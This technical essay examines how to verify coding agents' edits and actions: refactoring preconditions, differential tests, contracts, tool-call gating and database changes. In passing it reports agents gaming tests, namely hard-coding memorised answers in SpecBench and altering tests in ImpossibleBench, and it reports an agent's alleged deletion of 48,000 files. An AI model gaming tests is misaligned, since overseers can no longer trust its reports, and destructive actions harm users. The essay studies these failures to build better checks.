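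The separate tools made agents more consistent. The estimated chance of solving the same issue in all nine attempts rose from 2.0% to 9.4% for Qwen3Coder-30B, the weakest of the three models, and from 25.2% to 28.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is probably because the agents made fewer malformed commands and broken edits. Those mistakes tend to be visible, unlike a redirected method call.

In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) removed all of an agent's usual tools and let it act only by running code. The agent could still change any file by writing a small program, so nothing constrained its edits. Success rates stayed within three percentage points of those with ordinary tools. Costs ranged from about 25% lower to 14% higher, although the increase was not statistically significant.

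| Tools | What they checked | What the experiment measured |
|---|---|---|
| CodeStruct | Grammar, one file at a time | Issues solved, editing errors, cost |
| Language server in Xu's renames | Nothing; it listed references | Complete renames, cost |
| Language-server feedback in RefactorPlatform | Errors in the code after an edit | Structural tests passed, cost |
| Separate search, view and replace tools | Text, not meaning | Issues solved, consistency, cost |
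| Code execution only | Nothing | Tasks solved, cost |
| CoRenameAgent | IntelliJ IDEA's preconditions | Whether it chose the same renames as developers |

Only CoRenameAgent used preconditions, so these experiments don't show that preconditions fail to help. A higher success rate also doesn't necessarily mean less damage, because an agent could solve more issues and still do more harm when it fails.

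### The experiment that would settle the matter

CoRenameAgent comes closest to the proposal, since it can change code only through IntelliJ IDEA's rename operation. Bellur and colleagues report that its renames caused no compilation or semantic errors. When GPT-4o-mini edited the code by itself, between 45% and 92% of the files it modified failed to compile, depending on the project.

This comparison is weaker evidence for checked operations than it looks, because the two systems also differed in other ways. GPT-4o-mini couldn't see the whole project, so it couldn't update callers in other files. CoRenameAgent could search the project, and a person or a simulated developer approved its renames. Bellur and colleagues also didn't test separately for changed behaviour.

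A better experiment would give one model the same refactoring tasks under four sets of rules:

| Tools for refactoring | After a refusal |
|---|---|
| Free-form edits, with a compiler and tests | No refusals |
| An engine with its preconditions switched off | No refusals |
| An engine with its preconditions on | The agent may edit the text itself |
| An engine with its preconditions on | The agent must choose another operation or stop |

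In every case the agent would have the same search tools, compiler and tests. An engine without preconditions would still update every reference it can find. If the agent did equally well with preconditions on and off, the benefit would come from the automatic updates, not the checks. Researchers have already switched off individual preconditions in Eclipse to find overly strong ones, so this part of the experiment is feasible.

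The tasks should be refactorings that developers have requested. A second set could contain traps, such as renaming `record` to `charge`, but it needs its own score. If half the tasks were traps, preconditions would look far more useful than they are in ordinary work.

To measure damage, researchers could combine hidden tests with differential fuzzing and have programmers inspect the differences. They should include code the engine can't access, such as another company's subclass or a configuration file that names a method. Otherwise the experiment would rely on the same closed-world assumption as the engine and miss the same failures. Because an agent could avoid all damage by refusing every request, researchers would also have to count unfinished tasks.

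The experiment would have to be large. Suppose free-form edits silently change behaviour in 2% of refactorings and checked operations in 1%. Researchers would need about 2,300 refactorings under each set of rules to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. Xu's six renames and Liu and colleagues' 22 bad solutions are far too few.

### What refusals and missing operations cost

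An engine can make an agent safer only on the changes it supports. Let c be the share of an agent's changes for which the engine has an operation, and r the share of those that it refuses and the agent then makes by hand. Let f be the failure rate of free-form edits and k the failure rate of checked operations. The overall failure rate is then

```
(1 − c) · f   +   c · r · f   +   c · (1 − r) · k
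```

The three terms cover unsupported changes, refused changes and changes that the engine carries out. Suppose free-form edits fail 5% of the time, checked operations fail 0.5% of the time, and the engine refuses one request in ten. The overall failure rate then falls from 5% to about 1.8% if the engine supports 80% of the changes, but only to 4.2% if it supports 20%.

Current agents may be closer to the lower figure. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) repeatedly asked agents to refactor the same code and classified the results. Named operations such as rename, move, extract and inline made up 7.2% to 20.6% of the outcomes, depending on the model. Much of the rest was ordinary editing. Repeating the request may have encouraged unnecessary changes, and agents sometimes undid and redid their own work. Agents might also choose named operations more often if they had a menu of refactorings.

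The formula treats all free-form edits as equally risky, which isn't realistic. When *From Cosmetic to Structural* (2026) asked an agent only to improve a program's maintainability, between 41% and 57% of its refactorings were variable renames, which usually preserved behaviour but did little for the code's quality. When the agent received specific quality measurements, it extracted methods much more often, and these deeper changes were more likely to break something. An engine would be most useful for these riskier changes, but the tools JetBrains, Kiro and Serena give agents don't include extract method.

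The changes a refactoring tool refuses are likely to be riskier than average, because its preconditions are meant to block unsafe changes. If an agent responds to a refusal by editing the text itself, it makes the changes that most need checking without the tool's checks. If it abandons them instead, it loses some harmless changes, because many preconditions are overly strong.

Something similar happened in an experiment with warnings. *TDAD* (2026) gave an agent a map of the tests that a change might affect. With the map, the agent made no change in 26% of its tasks, up from 14%, and solved 29% of the issues, down from 31%. But in a later test of only 25 issues, a different model and agent submitted more changes with a version of the map and solved 32% of the issues, up from 24%. A useful refusal could likewise help an agent find a safe alternative, as when the programmer renames `Account.charge`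 to `debit` before renaming `record` to `charge`.

Free-form editing also leaves work unfinished. *SWE-Bench ProMax* (2026) found that incomplete refactoring was the main failure of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 on large changes. The agents usually changed the central files but missed other places that needed the same change. A rename operation would update the missed calls in one step, but not necessarily the documentation and configuration files that the agents also missed.

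For changes that no engine supports, faster checks can still remove some mistakes. *RefactorAssist* (2026) recommends correcting common syntactic and structural errors with fixed rules before running any tests, which is fast because it doesn't require another call to a model. CodeStruct's grammar check is similarly fast. Checking relationships across a whole project takes more work because the tool must keep an index of every file and update it after each edit.

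### Do better models need the checks less?

Better models already gain less from tools that make editing easier. CodeStruct raised GPT-5-nano's score by 20.8 percentage points and GPT-5's by 1.2. Separate editing tools improved consistency most for the weakest model. Yang and colleagues describe a similar change over time. In 2024, an agent with specially designed tools solved 10.7 percentage points more issues than one with a plain shell. Since then, a newer model has solved more than 74% of SWE-bench Verified using only shell commands, run through a program of about 100 lines.

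Those tools mostly prevent clumsy errors, such as quoting the old text incorrectly. A model can stop making such errors and still misjudge which method a call will reach. The two kinds of error may not decline at the same speed, and none of these studies measures the rate of silent changes for the strongest current models. Training may also reduce that rate. Ebrahimi and colleagues, for instance, used an engine's preconditions to select training exercises for a model that then works without the engine.

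An agent that makes fewer mistakes per edit can still do as much damage overall if developers have it make more edits. If a new model makes a tenth as many mistakes per edit but ten times as many edits, the expected number of mistakes stays the same.

Checked operations reduce damage only if the engine fails less often than the model would on the same changes, so engines need to be more reliable as models improve. For simple Java refactorings this seems likely, although nobody has measured it directly, but for Python it is less clear. The expert who reviewed Rope's refactorings found that 29% had changed behaviour, compared with 18.6% of GPT-4o's rewrites in the fuzzing study. The tasks were too different for a fair comparison, but a strong model confined to an engine as unreliable as Rope could well do more damage than one that edits freely and runs the tests.

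## What can be checked when an edit is meant to change behaviour?

Suppose the company decides to bill trial renewals at half price and asks a coding agent to make the change. The `renew` method has grown since the earlier examples. It now charges the price, logs it and extends the trial by 30 days:

```java
class TrialAccount extends Account {
    void record(int amount) {
        log("trial charge: " + amount);
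    }

    void renew() {
        charge(30);        // price
        record(30);        // log the price
        extend(30);        // 30 more days
    }
}
```

A customer with a balance of 100 should have 85 left after renewing, instead of the 70 that the old program leaves.

### Why the old program can't be the standard

The comparison with refactoring breaks down in four steps:

1. To check a change, a tool needs to know what the program should do afterwards.
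2. For a refactoring, the old program provides this. Whatever it outputs for an input, the new program must output too.
3. A bug fix or new feature has to change the output for at least one input.
4. For that input the old output is no longer the right one, so the right one has to come from somewhere else.

Step 2 makes refactoring engines practical because it doesn't require a specification, a precise statement of what a program should do, which programmers rarely write. Tools that prove two versions of a program equivalent don't need one either. The simplest method is to put both versions of a function into one small program, give them the same arbitrary input and try to prove that the outputs always match. Sayedoff and Strichman (2022) point out in *Regression verification of unbalanced recursive functions with multiple calls (long version)* that this comparison won't reveal any bugs the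 two versions share.

For a bug fix, requiring the same output for every input "rejects the very edit being made", as Charalambous, Menezes and colleagues (2026), in *Partial Contracts Suffice*, put it. Fixes still need checking, though. They cite research on major operating systems in which between 14.8% and 24.4% of fixes made after release were themselves incorrect. Their solution is to keep the old program as the standard only where it was right:

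```
conditional equivalence:  for every input x that P handles correctly:
                          output(P, x) = output(P′, x)
```

In the billing program, the old version now handles every trial renewal incorrectly and everything else correctly. Conditional equivalence would therefore catch an edit that also halved the price for paying customers. But it allows any result for a trial renewal, so an edit that charged 3 instead of 15 would pass. Somebody also has to specify which inputs the old program handles correctly, because the code doesn't contain that information.

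### How much of an agent's work is refactoring?

In *Agentic Refactoring*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 14,998 commits (saved sets of changes) that coding agents made to open-source Java projects. In 3,907 of them (26.1%), the commit message indicated refactoring and a detection tool found at least one refactoring. The tool found none in 9,209 commits (61%).

The 26.1% is a rough estimate. The researchers identified intent by matching messages against a list of patterns, some as broad as "Fix" and "Add". When they later used a language model to classify the 3,907 commits by purpose, it labelled 11.4% as bug fixes. OpenAI's Codex made 89.3% of all the commits, so the figure is weak evidence about other agents, and it covers only public Java projects.

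Agents also refactor while making other changes. Of the 51,412 refactorings the tool found, 36.6% were in the remaining commits, such as ones that added a feature and renamed a few variables. Refactoring is therefore common in agents' work, but most of their commits probably contain something that a refactoring engine couldn't approve.

### Changes that pass the checks and are still unwanted

An engine can also allow a change that nobody should make. If no other method is called `refund`, renaming `charge` to `refund` satisfies all of Opdyke's clauses. The program runs as before, but a programmer who reads `refund(30)` will think the customer is getting money back.

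Existing bugs pass the checks too. Suppose `renew` should turn away customers who can't afford the price, but nobody wrote the code to do this. A refactoring engine will preserve the omission through every rename and move. An agent could make the bug harder to notice by renaming the method `renewIfAffordable`.

Other refactorings are harmless but achieve little. Horikawa and colleagues counted code smells before and after the agents' refactoring commits, and the median change was zero. Code smells are patterns, such as overlong methods, that often indicate poor design. Clearer names don't affect this count, so some of the changes may still have been useful, but a reviewer had to read all of them.

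Agents also make unnecessary edits during ordinary tasks. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) studied 7,660 successful attempts by 18 models. They removed one block of changed lines at a time, reran the task's tests, and counted the block as unneeded if the tests still passed. On SWE-bench Verified, an average of 11% of the code blocks in an agent's solution were unneeded, compared with about 14% for human developers.

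A preservation check would have caught most of these blocks if the agent had presented them as refactorings. When Goel and colleagues ran further tests on them, 89% changed the program's behaviour, for example by raising an error on inputs close to those in the task. The other 11% were blocks such as duplicate checks, which an engine would not need to refuse.

"Unneeded" here means only that the tests don't require the block. When the researchers also took the behaviour of the developers' solutions into account, agents did 4.5 percentage points worse than developers instead of 2.3 points better, although that comparison naturally favours the developers. When asked to review its own changes, the agent found only 36% of the unneeded code, and about a third of what it flagged was needed.

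### What can take the old program's place?

When an edit is meant to change behaviour, programmers can check it against several substitutes for the old program. The table applies these to two possible mistakes in the half-price task. In one, the agent misreads the request and charges 20 instead of 15. In the other, it sets the right price but shortens the extension from 30 days to 15.

| Substitute | Who writes it | Does it catch a price of 20? | Does it catch the lost days? |
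|---|---|---|---|
| Types | Programmers, in the code | No | Only if prices and days have different types and the code confuses them |
| Tests | Programmers or the agent | If a test expects a balance of 85 | If a test checks the expiry date |
| Contracts | Programmers, or a model whose proposals a verifier checks | If the contract gives the new price | If the contract covers the expiry date |
| Formal specification with a proof | Specialists, or a model working from the request | If the specification gives the new price | If the specification covers the expiry date |
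| Differential tests with declared differences | Whoever describes the change | If the description gives the new price | If any test reveals the expiry date |

Types are the easiest to check because the compiler checks them every time. In the billing program, prices and days are both whole numbers, so the compiler accepts one in place of the other. If money and days had separate types, it would reject a price passed to `extend`. But 15 and 20 would still have the same type, so the compiler would not catch one used in place of the other.

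Other static checks have the same weakness. *REFINE* (Waseem, Ahmad and Abrahamsson, 2026) describes a system that has a model refactor Java files and then checks, for example, that public methods keep their signatures and that at least 85% of the original methods remain. In 1,350 results from three recent models, the checks found removed public methods and altered assertions. Waseem and colleagues stress that passing such checks doesn't prove that behaviour is unchanged, and recommend compiling, testing and human review as well.

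A test is more specific. For example, it can renew a trial account with a balance of 100 and expect a new balance of 85. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* recommends recording separately who chose the input, who decided the expected output and what confirmed that the expected output was right. With a coding agent, the model that wrote the code may also have chosen the input and the expected output, and nothing may have confirmed that output. If the agent misreads "half price" as a third off, it will write code that charges 20 and a test that expects 80, and the test will pass.

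At a minimum, a new test should fail on the old program and pass on the new one. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' fixes for slow code and found that the tests accompanying 17 of 28 accepted fixes also passed on the unfixed version. In the billing program, a test that only checks whether renewing lowers the balance would have the same flaw, since it passes at any price.

Software can enforce this minimum. The tool in Haratian, Akar and Tüzün (2026), *ADAPT*, runs an agent's tests on both versions of the code and sends the agent back to improve them. With GPT-5 mini, it produced at least one test that failed before the change and passed after it for 383 of 426 changes. However, the tool treats the new code as the specification. If an edit charged the wrong price, the tool would produce a test that expects that price. The test would catch later accidental changes to the price without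 showing that it was right. Even this would be an improvement for many projects. Haratian and colleagues cite a study of 160 popular GitHub repositories in which, on average, 63% of the accepted changes to production code didn't touch any test files.

Agents' tests are reasonably good at detecting bugs when the original solution is correct. Goel and colleagues inserted 1,962 small bugs into successful solutions. The agents' own tests caught 68% of them, compared with 77% for the benchmark's tests and 46% for the tests already in the same files. But tests cover only some inputs, and existing tests missed about a fifth of the faulty rewrites in the fuzzing study described earlier.

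A contract covers every input. It combines a function's precondition and postcondition with a list of the data the function may change. (Contracts can also govern tools that act outside the code, but here they describe a function.) One for `renew` might be:

```
requires:    the trial is active
ensures:     balance = old balance − 15
             expiry  = old expiry + 30 days
may change:  balance, expiry, log
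```

A verifier then tries to prove that the code satisfies the contract. If the author leaves out the line about 30 days, an edit that extends the trial by only 15 days will pass, because the contract allows the method to change the expiry date.

Programmers rarely write contracts, so Charalambous and colleagues have a language model propose them for programs in C. The verifier accepts a proposed contract only if it can prove that the old version of the function satisfies the contract. A wrong proposal therefore doesn't make the check unsound.

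The main example is a function that shrinks a box. The old version reduces the width by 2 but not the height, and the new version fixes this. Another function calls it but uses only the width. The contract therefore gives a rule only for the width, so the verifier can prove that the caller gets the same result from both versions. Because the check ignores the height, it accepts the fix, but it would also accept a new version that set the height to zero.

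This method is good at detecting accidental damage. On a public collection of program pairs, it never declared two different programs equivalent in the cases it could decide. It doesn't detect a change that makes a function run forever, and it can't determine whether the intended part of a change is correct.

A formal specification can describe the whole task instead of one function. In *SpecGuard* (2026), a model reads the task description and the code, but not the tests, and writes a specification in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. This is meant to find tasks whose description and tests contradict each other before an agent starts work. Because the specification comes from the task description, it doesn't inherit mistakes from the tests or the new code.

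Writing a specification forces somebody to settle questions that the request leaves open. For example, if the full price later rises to 25 and the program counts only whole units, somebody must decide whether half price is 12 or 13. A proof can show that the code rounds down as specified, but only the company knows whether it wants to round down.

The remaining substitute keeps as much of the old program as possible. A differential test runs both versions on the same inputs, as SafeRefactor does for refactorings. For a behaviour-changing edit, somebody declares the expected differences in advance:

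```
trial renewal:    the balance falls by 15 instead of 30
                  the logged amount is 15 instead of 30
everything else:  no difference
```

This is the only substitute that can catch the lost days even if nobody thought about expiry dates. A generated test that renews an account and prints its expiry date will give different results on the two versions, and the declaration doesn't include that difference.

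*Testora* (2025) generates tests for the code changed in a pull request, which is a set of changes submitted for review. It runs the tests on the old and new versions, then uses the pull request's written description to classify each difference in behaviour as intended or unintended. It found 19 real problems. Each pull request took about 12 minutes of computing time and cost less than a cent.

The tests first have to reach the changed code, which may be deep inside a program. *DiffTestGen* (Hu, Cadar and Pradel, 2026) helps a model reach it by finding the public functions that eventually call it. The tool counts a difference if the outputs don't match, if only one version fails, or if both fail with different types of error. It found at least one difference in 78.2% of 463 pull requests. In the rest, either the behaviour hadn't changed or the tests missed the difference.

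If the agent writes both the description and the code, both may contain the same misunderstanding. For example, if the agent wrongly thinks the request was for a discount of a third, its description will still match its code. To catch the mistake, the person who made the request has to write the description or read it.

### Passing the tests without doing the task

Programmers check most behaviour-changing edits with tests. A coding agent can see many of these tests and keeps working until they pass, so passing them is weaker evidence that the program works.

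*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on 30 large programming tasks, from a parser for a data format to an operating system kernel. For each task, the agent received a specification and tests that each covered one feature. Hidden tests combined those features. For a database, the visible tests checked joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a hidden test did both in one query. A program that met the specification would pass both the visible and the hidden tests.

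The agents passed almost all the visible tests. Claude Code's score on the hidden tests was 43 to 48 percentage points lower, depending on how the researchers organised its search for a solution. The 90th-percentile gap between visible and hidden scores grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. In one extreme case, an agent asked for a compiler wrote 2,900 lines that looked up memorised answers to the test inputs.

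Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, meaning that the agent games the measure of success. Some of it may be poor engineering, since an agent that isn't trying to cheat can still build features that don't work together. A programmer who sees only the visible tests can't tell poor engineering from cheating.

During a refactoring, no test should need a new expected result, so a tool can forbid the agent to change those results. But the half-price task makes some old tests wrong. If one of them expects a balance of 70 after a trial renewal, somebody has to change it to 85. An agent allowed to do this can also change a test that has correctly detected a mistake. *SpecGuard* cites the ImpossibleBench experiment, in which researchers made tests contradict the task. Agents commonly altered the tests or hard-coded the expected outputs instead of reporting the contradiction.

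Human reviewers also reject many solutions that pass tests. The AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) asked four maintainers, who decide which changes an open-source project accepts, to review 296 AI-written solutions to SWE-bench Verified tasks. They would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the benchmark's tests. This figure is adjusted for disagreement among reviewers, because the maintainers approved only 68% of a sample of human-written changes that the projects had accepted.

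Some of the rejected solutions didn't fix the reported problem or broke other code, which better tests might have revealed. Others were badly written, and no check on behaviour can detect that. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to respond to comments, so current agents may do better.

### Splitting the half-price task

A refactoring engine can't approve the new price, but it can do much of the surrounding work. Suppose the programmer also wants a clearer name for `record`, which has 40 calls in 12 other files. The agent could divide the task into three commits:

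1. The engine renames `record` to `logCharge` and updates the calls.
2. The engine extracts the price into a new method, `renewalPrice`, and uses it in the two places where `renew` needs the price.
3. The agent changes the price from 30 to 15 with a free-form edit.

The result is:

```java
void renew() {
    charge(renewalPrice());
    logCharge(renewalPrice());
    extend(30);
}

int renewalPrice() {
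    return 15;             // commit 3: was 30
}
```

After the first two commits, every old test should pass unchanged and a differential test should show no difference. Only the third commit needs a declared difference and new expected results.

The project's build server could also repeat the two engine operations on the old code and compare the result with what the agent submitted. If the text didn't match, the agent must have changed something without using the engine. This check would prevent an agent from hiding a free-form edit in a commit labelled as refactoring.

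A reviewer then doesn't have to inspect 40 renamed calls for typing errors. But there is still some reading to do:

- The line with the new price, together with the list of places that call `renewalPrice`.
- Any test whose expected result changed, such as 70 becoming 85.
- The new names, because the engine can't judge whether they are misleading.
- Anything the engine couldn't see, such as the nightly job that looks up `record` in a configuration file, or a web page that still advertises the old price.
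- Which uses of the number 30 the engine replaced in the second commit.

The last item is easy to overlook. An engine may offer to replace every occurrence of a selected value. If the agent accepts, the final line of `renew` becomes `extend(renewalPrice())`. The program still behaves as before, because the price and the number of days are both 30. The preconditions hold and all the tests pass. After the third commit changes one line, trial customers pay half price but also get only half as many days.

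The engine made no mistake. The second commit was harmless by itself, but it linked two numbers that only happened to be equal, so the next edit had a wider effect. The reviewer can trust the engine to preserve behaviour in that commit but still has to check whether the new method makes sense. Separate types for money and days would have stopped this mistake at the second commit.

Some requests don't divide this neatly. If the company wants to let customers pay in instalments, refactoring might prepare the existing code for the change, but most of the work will be writing new code.

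### Does the separation help reviewers?

Horikawa and colleagues advise developers to tell agents not to refactor beyond the task and to put any clean-up in a separate commit or pull request. They reason that a reviewer of a mixed change has to work out which parts should not change behaviour.

di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, tested the benefit of separation with 28 professional developers and students. The participants reviewed about 100 changed lines in a small Java game. The changes consisted of a refactoring, which moved a method's logic into a parent class, and a new feature, which controlled how one of the enemies moved. The researchers had planted three bugs. Half the participants received everything in one pull request, and the other half received the refactoring and the feature separately.

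| | One pull request | Two pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs found, out of a possible 42 | 20 | 17 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 |
| Median review time | 13.9 minutes | 12.7 minutes |

Only the difference in false alarms was statistically significant. One reviewer of the combined version objected that only one class used a certain method, when several related classes did. Separation therefore seems to reduce confusion, but there is no evidence here that it helps people find more bugs. Both groups missed more than half of the bugs.

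With 14 people in each group and a program of about 3,000 lines, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also didn't test the main way checked operations might save reviewers time. Nobody had verified the refactoring in advance, so reviewers who received it separately still had to read all of it. A better test would be to tell one group that an engine had produced the refactoring, and measure whether they found more bugs in the feature with the time they saved.

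## Can preconditions govern actions that are not code edits?

After a reviewer approves the half-price change, a coding agent can also put it into service. An agent with a shell can install a package, change the structure of a database or deploy a new version to the company's servers. Much of what these commands do happens outside the source code, where a refactoring engine can't check it. But preconditions are older than refactoring engines. Researchers originally defined them for programs in general and for robot actions, and recent systems apply them to an agent's tool calls.

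### Preconditions before refactoring

In 1969, Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, introduced a notation for what a piece of program does, now known as a Hoare triple:

```
P {Q} R
```

It means that if condition P is true before program Q runs, condition R will be true when Q finishes. For the billing program, one true triple is:

```
balance = 100  {charge(30)}  balance = 70
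```

Triples can be chained. If P {Q₁} R₁ and R₁ {Q₂} R both hold, and P is true at the start, R will be true after Q₁ and Q₂ have run in that order. The postconditions that Roberts added to refactorings connect one refactoring to the next in the same way.

A triple describes what a program does but doesn't stop it from running. If the balance is 20, the triple above is still true but gives no information about the result. A tool that won't run the program when P is false adds a rule that isn't in the triple. R also needn't mention everything that Q changes, so the triple would still be true if `charge` erased the log. The whole purpose of a deployment command is its side effects, but Hoare's rules assume that evaluating an expression has none. If a language allows side effects in expressions, somebody has to prove their absence before using the rules.

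Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, applied preconditions to physical actions. STRIPS was a planning program for a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. It described each possible action by a name, a precondition and two lists of effects. The add list contains statements that become true, and the delete list contains statements that may no longer be true. Brachman and Levesque (2005) give an example in which the robot pushes something into the next room. For a box, the description amounts to this:

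```
action:        push the box through the door, from the office to the hall
precondition:  the robot is in the office
               the box is in the office
               the door joins the office and the hall
delete list:   "the robot is in the office", "the box is in the office"
add list:      "the robot is in the hall", "the box is in the hall"
```

STRIPS starts with a list of statements about the world and searches for a sequence of actions that leads to the goal. While it plans, only the list changes. Nilsson and Fikes distinguish the operator, which updates the list, from the routine that moves the robot. If a door on the robot's route is locked and the list has no statement about locks, the plan is valid but the robot can't get through.

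A tool that acts on a database or a server may be working from a description that is wrong or out of date. A refactoring engine mostly avoids this problem because it analyses the same program text that it changes.

### What an action leaves unchanged

To plan several steps ahead, a program also needs to know what each action doesn't change. This is awkward to state in logic, a difficulty AI researchers call the frame problem. *The Frame Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an example with two rules, one that painting an object gives it a new colour and another that moving an object gives it a new position. Suppose somebody paints a red object blue and then moves it to the garden. The rules imply that it is in the garden, but not that it is still blue, because they don't rule out that moving it changed its colour.

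A programmer could add a rule for each thing that an action leaves alone. With M actions and N properties, this takes almost M × N rules. An agent with 50 tools, working on a system with 200 relevant properties, would need nearly 10,000. STRIPS avoids this by assuming that an action changes only what its lists mention:

```
facts after  =  (facts before − delete list) ∪ add list
```

Researchers have since found more general solutions, and the encyclopedia describes the technical problem as more or less solved. But these solutions don't help if the lists are incomplete. When a robot takes a cup from a cupboard, a spoon in the cup moves too. Nilsson and Fikes dealt with a similar case, in which a robot moves one of two adjacent boxes. They required every derived statement, such as "these boxes are neighbours", to be stored with the facts it depends on. A company would have to record the same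 kind of dependencies for every report and program that uses its database. Otherwise a tool that relies on the lists makes the same closed-world assumption as a refactoring engine.

An accident in September 2026 shows how an action can affect more than expected. Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 of a developer's files, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*. The title of SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the deletion to junctions, which are links that make the contents of one folder appear inside another. A delete tool whose stated effect is to remove the files in a chosen folder may also delete files stored elsewhere if that folder contains a junction. A better precondition would follow every link and require each file's real location to be inside the folder, but whoever writes it has to think of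 junctions.

Preconditions are subject to what lecture notes from York University call the qualification problem. People assume that nothing unusual will prevent an action unless they know of an obstacle, and they take account of new facts as they learn them. But a tool with a fixed list of conditions can check only the conditions on that list.

### A contract for a weather service

Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ToolGate*, attach a precondition and a postcondition to every tool that an agent can call. ToolGate keeps a record of trusted facts, which starts with details from the user's request. When the model needs a tool, ToolGate does the following:

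1. It finds suitable tools and ranks them.
2. It skips any tool whose precondition doesn't hold in the record.
3. It calls the best remaining tool and checks the result against the postcondition.
4. If the result passes, ToolGate adds it to the record. Otherwise it discards the result and tries the next tool.

The contract for one weather service is:

```
tool:           Weather_API_GetCurrentWeather
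precondition:   exists(location)
postcondition:  the result has the fields temperature, condition and humidity
                temperature is a number
                condition is text
```

In the paper's example, a user asks about the weather in New York. The record contains a location, so the call to a weather service goes ahead. The service returns a temperature of 72 and the condition "sunny", but no humidity. ToolGate rejects the result and calls a second service, which returns the same values plus a humidity of 65.

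With a weather service, the extra call does no harm. But ToolGate checks a postcondition only after the tool has acted. Suppose the two tools were payment services, and the first took a customer's money but returned a receipt with a missing field. ToolGate's algorithm would discard the receipt and try the second service, so the customer might pay twice. The algorithm keeps the rejected result out of its record, but it has no step for undoing what the tool did.

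Liu and colleagues measured how many tasks agents completed in ToolBench, which offers more than 16,000 web services, and in three groups of tasks from MCP-Universe, which connects agents to running services. The table shows the average results for GPT-5.2 on the MCP-Universe tasks.

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| ToolGate | 57.0% |
| ToolGate without preconditions | 52.5% |
| ToolGate without postconditions | 46.2% |
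| ToolGate without either | 37.6% |
| ToolChain*, the best earlier method tested | 51.5% |

Both kinds of check therefore helped agents finish their work. In MCP-Universe, ToolGate rejected 29.4% of calls, 17.6% for failing a precondition and 11.8% for failing a postcondition. The most common reasons were that the model had invented a value, such as a file identifier (8.4% of calls), and that the service had returned nothing useful (6.3%). Most of these calls would probably have wasted time without damaging anything. The experiments didn't measure damage, so the rejection rate doesn't show how many accidents ToolGate prevented. The paper's conclusion describes ToolGate as a way to evaluate whether models know when to refuse a tool, but the experiments didn't test this.

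### Learning contracts from past calls

Someone has to write a contract for every tool and update it when the tool changes. In *Contract2Tool*, Babu and Iyer (2026) had language models infer the contracts instead. A model receives the tool's description, input and output formats, documentation and records of past calls. It then lists the facts the tool needs and the facts it produces, and labels the risk.

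Records of past calls can fill gaps in the documentation. For example, several models inferred that a calendar search produces a list of events, but an agent needs an event's identifier to change it. Software used the contracts to choose which tool to show the agent next. It showed the right tool at 84.1% of 283 steps with contracts that Claude Opus 4.8 had learned from documentation, and at every step with contracts learned from past calls.

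Babu and Iyer scored the contracts with F1, which combines the share of listed facts that are correct with the share of correct facts that are listed. A perfect score is 1. Using both documentation and past calls, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 for preconditions and 0.98 for effects. Its contracts exactly matched the hand-written ones for 77% of tools.

Agents running on four models then attempted 102 tasks. On average, they completed 98.0% of the tasks with the learned contracts and 99.0% with the hand-written ones. When they could see all 100 tools at once, they completed only 77.5%.

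This is good evidence that learned contracts help an agent use tools in the right order, but weaker evidence about safety, because the tools were invented and their results simulated. A precondition such as "the event's identifier is known" establishes that a deletion can work, but not that anyone wants it. The past calls were also mostly successful. A hundred successful deletions in which nobody needed a backup show that the tool removes data, but not that it should require a backup first.

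Risk labels were less accurate than preconditions. When the models had documentation but no past calls, their labels matched the hand-written ones only 67% of the time on average. Babu and Iyer recommend that people review learned contracts, especially for tools that send, delete or share something.

### Renaming a column in the production database

Suppose the company wants to rename the `balance` column in its `account` table to `credit`. The agent can do this in the production database, the one that serves real customers, with a single command:

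```sql
ALTER TABLE account RENAME COLUMN balance TO credit;
```

A programmer might give the agent a checked operation for this, with a contract modelled on a refactoring engine's rename:

```
operation:      rename_column(database, table, old, new)
precondition:   table exists in database
                table has a column called old
                table has no column called new
                no code in the billing repository still uses old
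postcondition:  new holds the values that old held
                table has no column called old
```

A tool can check the first three conditions by querying the database and the fourth by analysing the code. Even if all four hold, the rename can still stop the company from taking payments. The table shows what the precondition omits.

| What the precondition omits | What could go wrong | Condition to add |
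|---|---|---|
| Which database this is | The agent is connected to production instead of a test copy | The database's own label matches the one in the request |
| Backups | A later step damages the data, and the latest usable copy is a month old | A recent backup exists, and somebody has tested restoring it |
| Other services | Another team's reporting program still reads `balance` | Every service that uses the column is ready for the new name |
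| Authorisation | The user wanted a plan, not the change itself | A named person has approved this rename in this database |
| Timing | The rename interrupts the nightly billing run | No billing run is in progress or about to start |

Some of these conditions are hard to check. The tool could search the past 90 days of database access logs for other services that use the column, but this would miss a tax report that runs once a year. The approval has to come from a person, and no analysis of the code or the database can replace it.

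Timing is also more complicated than the table shows. The code in the repository may already use `credit` while the company's servers still run last week's version, which uses `balance`. If the database changes first, the old program fails until somebody deploys the new one. Deploying the new program first doesn't help, because it fails until the database changes, so no precondition for a single rename solves the problem.

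Programmers can instead split the change into steps:

1. Add a `credit` column and have the program write to both columns.
2. Copy the old values into `credit`.
3. Switch every program that reads `balance` to `credit`.
4. Stop writing to `balance` and remove it.

This resembles the wrapper method that kept the name `record` working after a rename. Each step needs its own precondition, but the company can undo the steps fairly easily until it removes the old column.

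A condition can also become false between the check and the action. Another agent might start a billing run a second after the tool finds that none is in progress. Some databases can combine a check and a change in a transaction, so that nothing else can alter the data between them, but a transaction can't control a program on another company's server.

### What can the company undo?

When an agent makes a bad edit to a source file, version control can restore the earlier text exactly, provided someone committed it. Reversing other actions may not undo all of their consequences.

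| Action | How to reverse it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Editing a source file | Restore the saved version | Nothing, if nobody has run the new code |
| Installing a package | Remove the package | Anything its installation script changed |
| Renaming a column | Rename it back | Payments that failed in the meantime |
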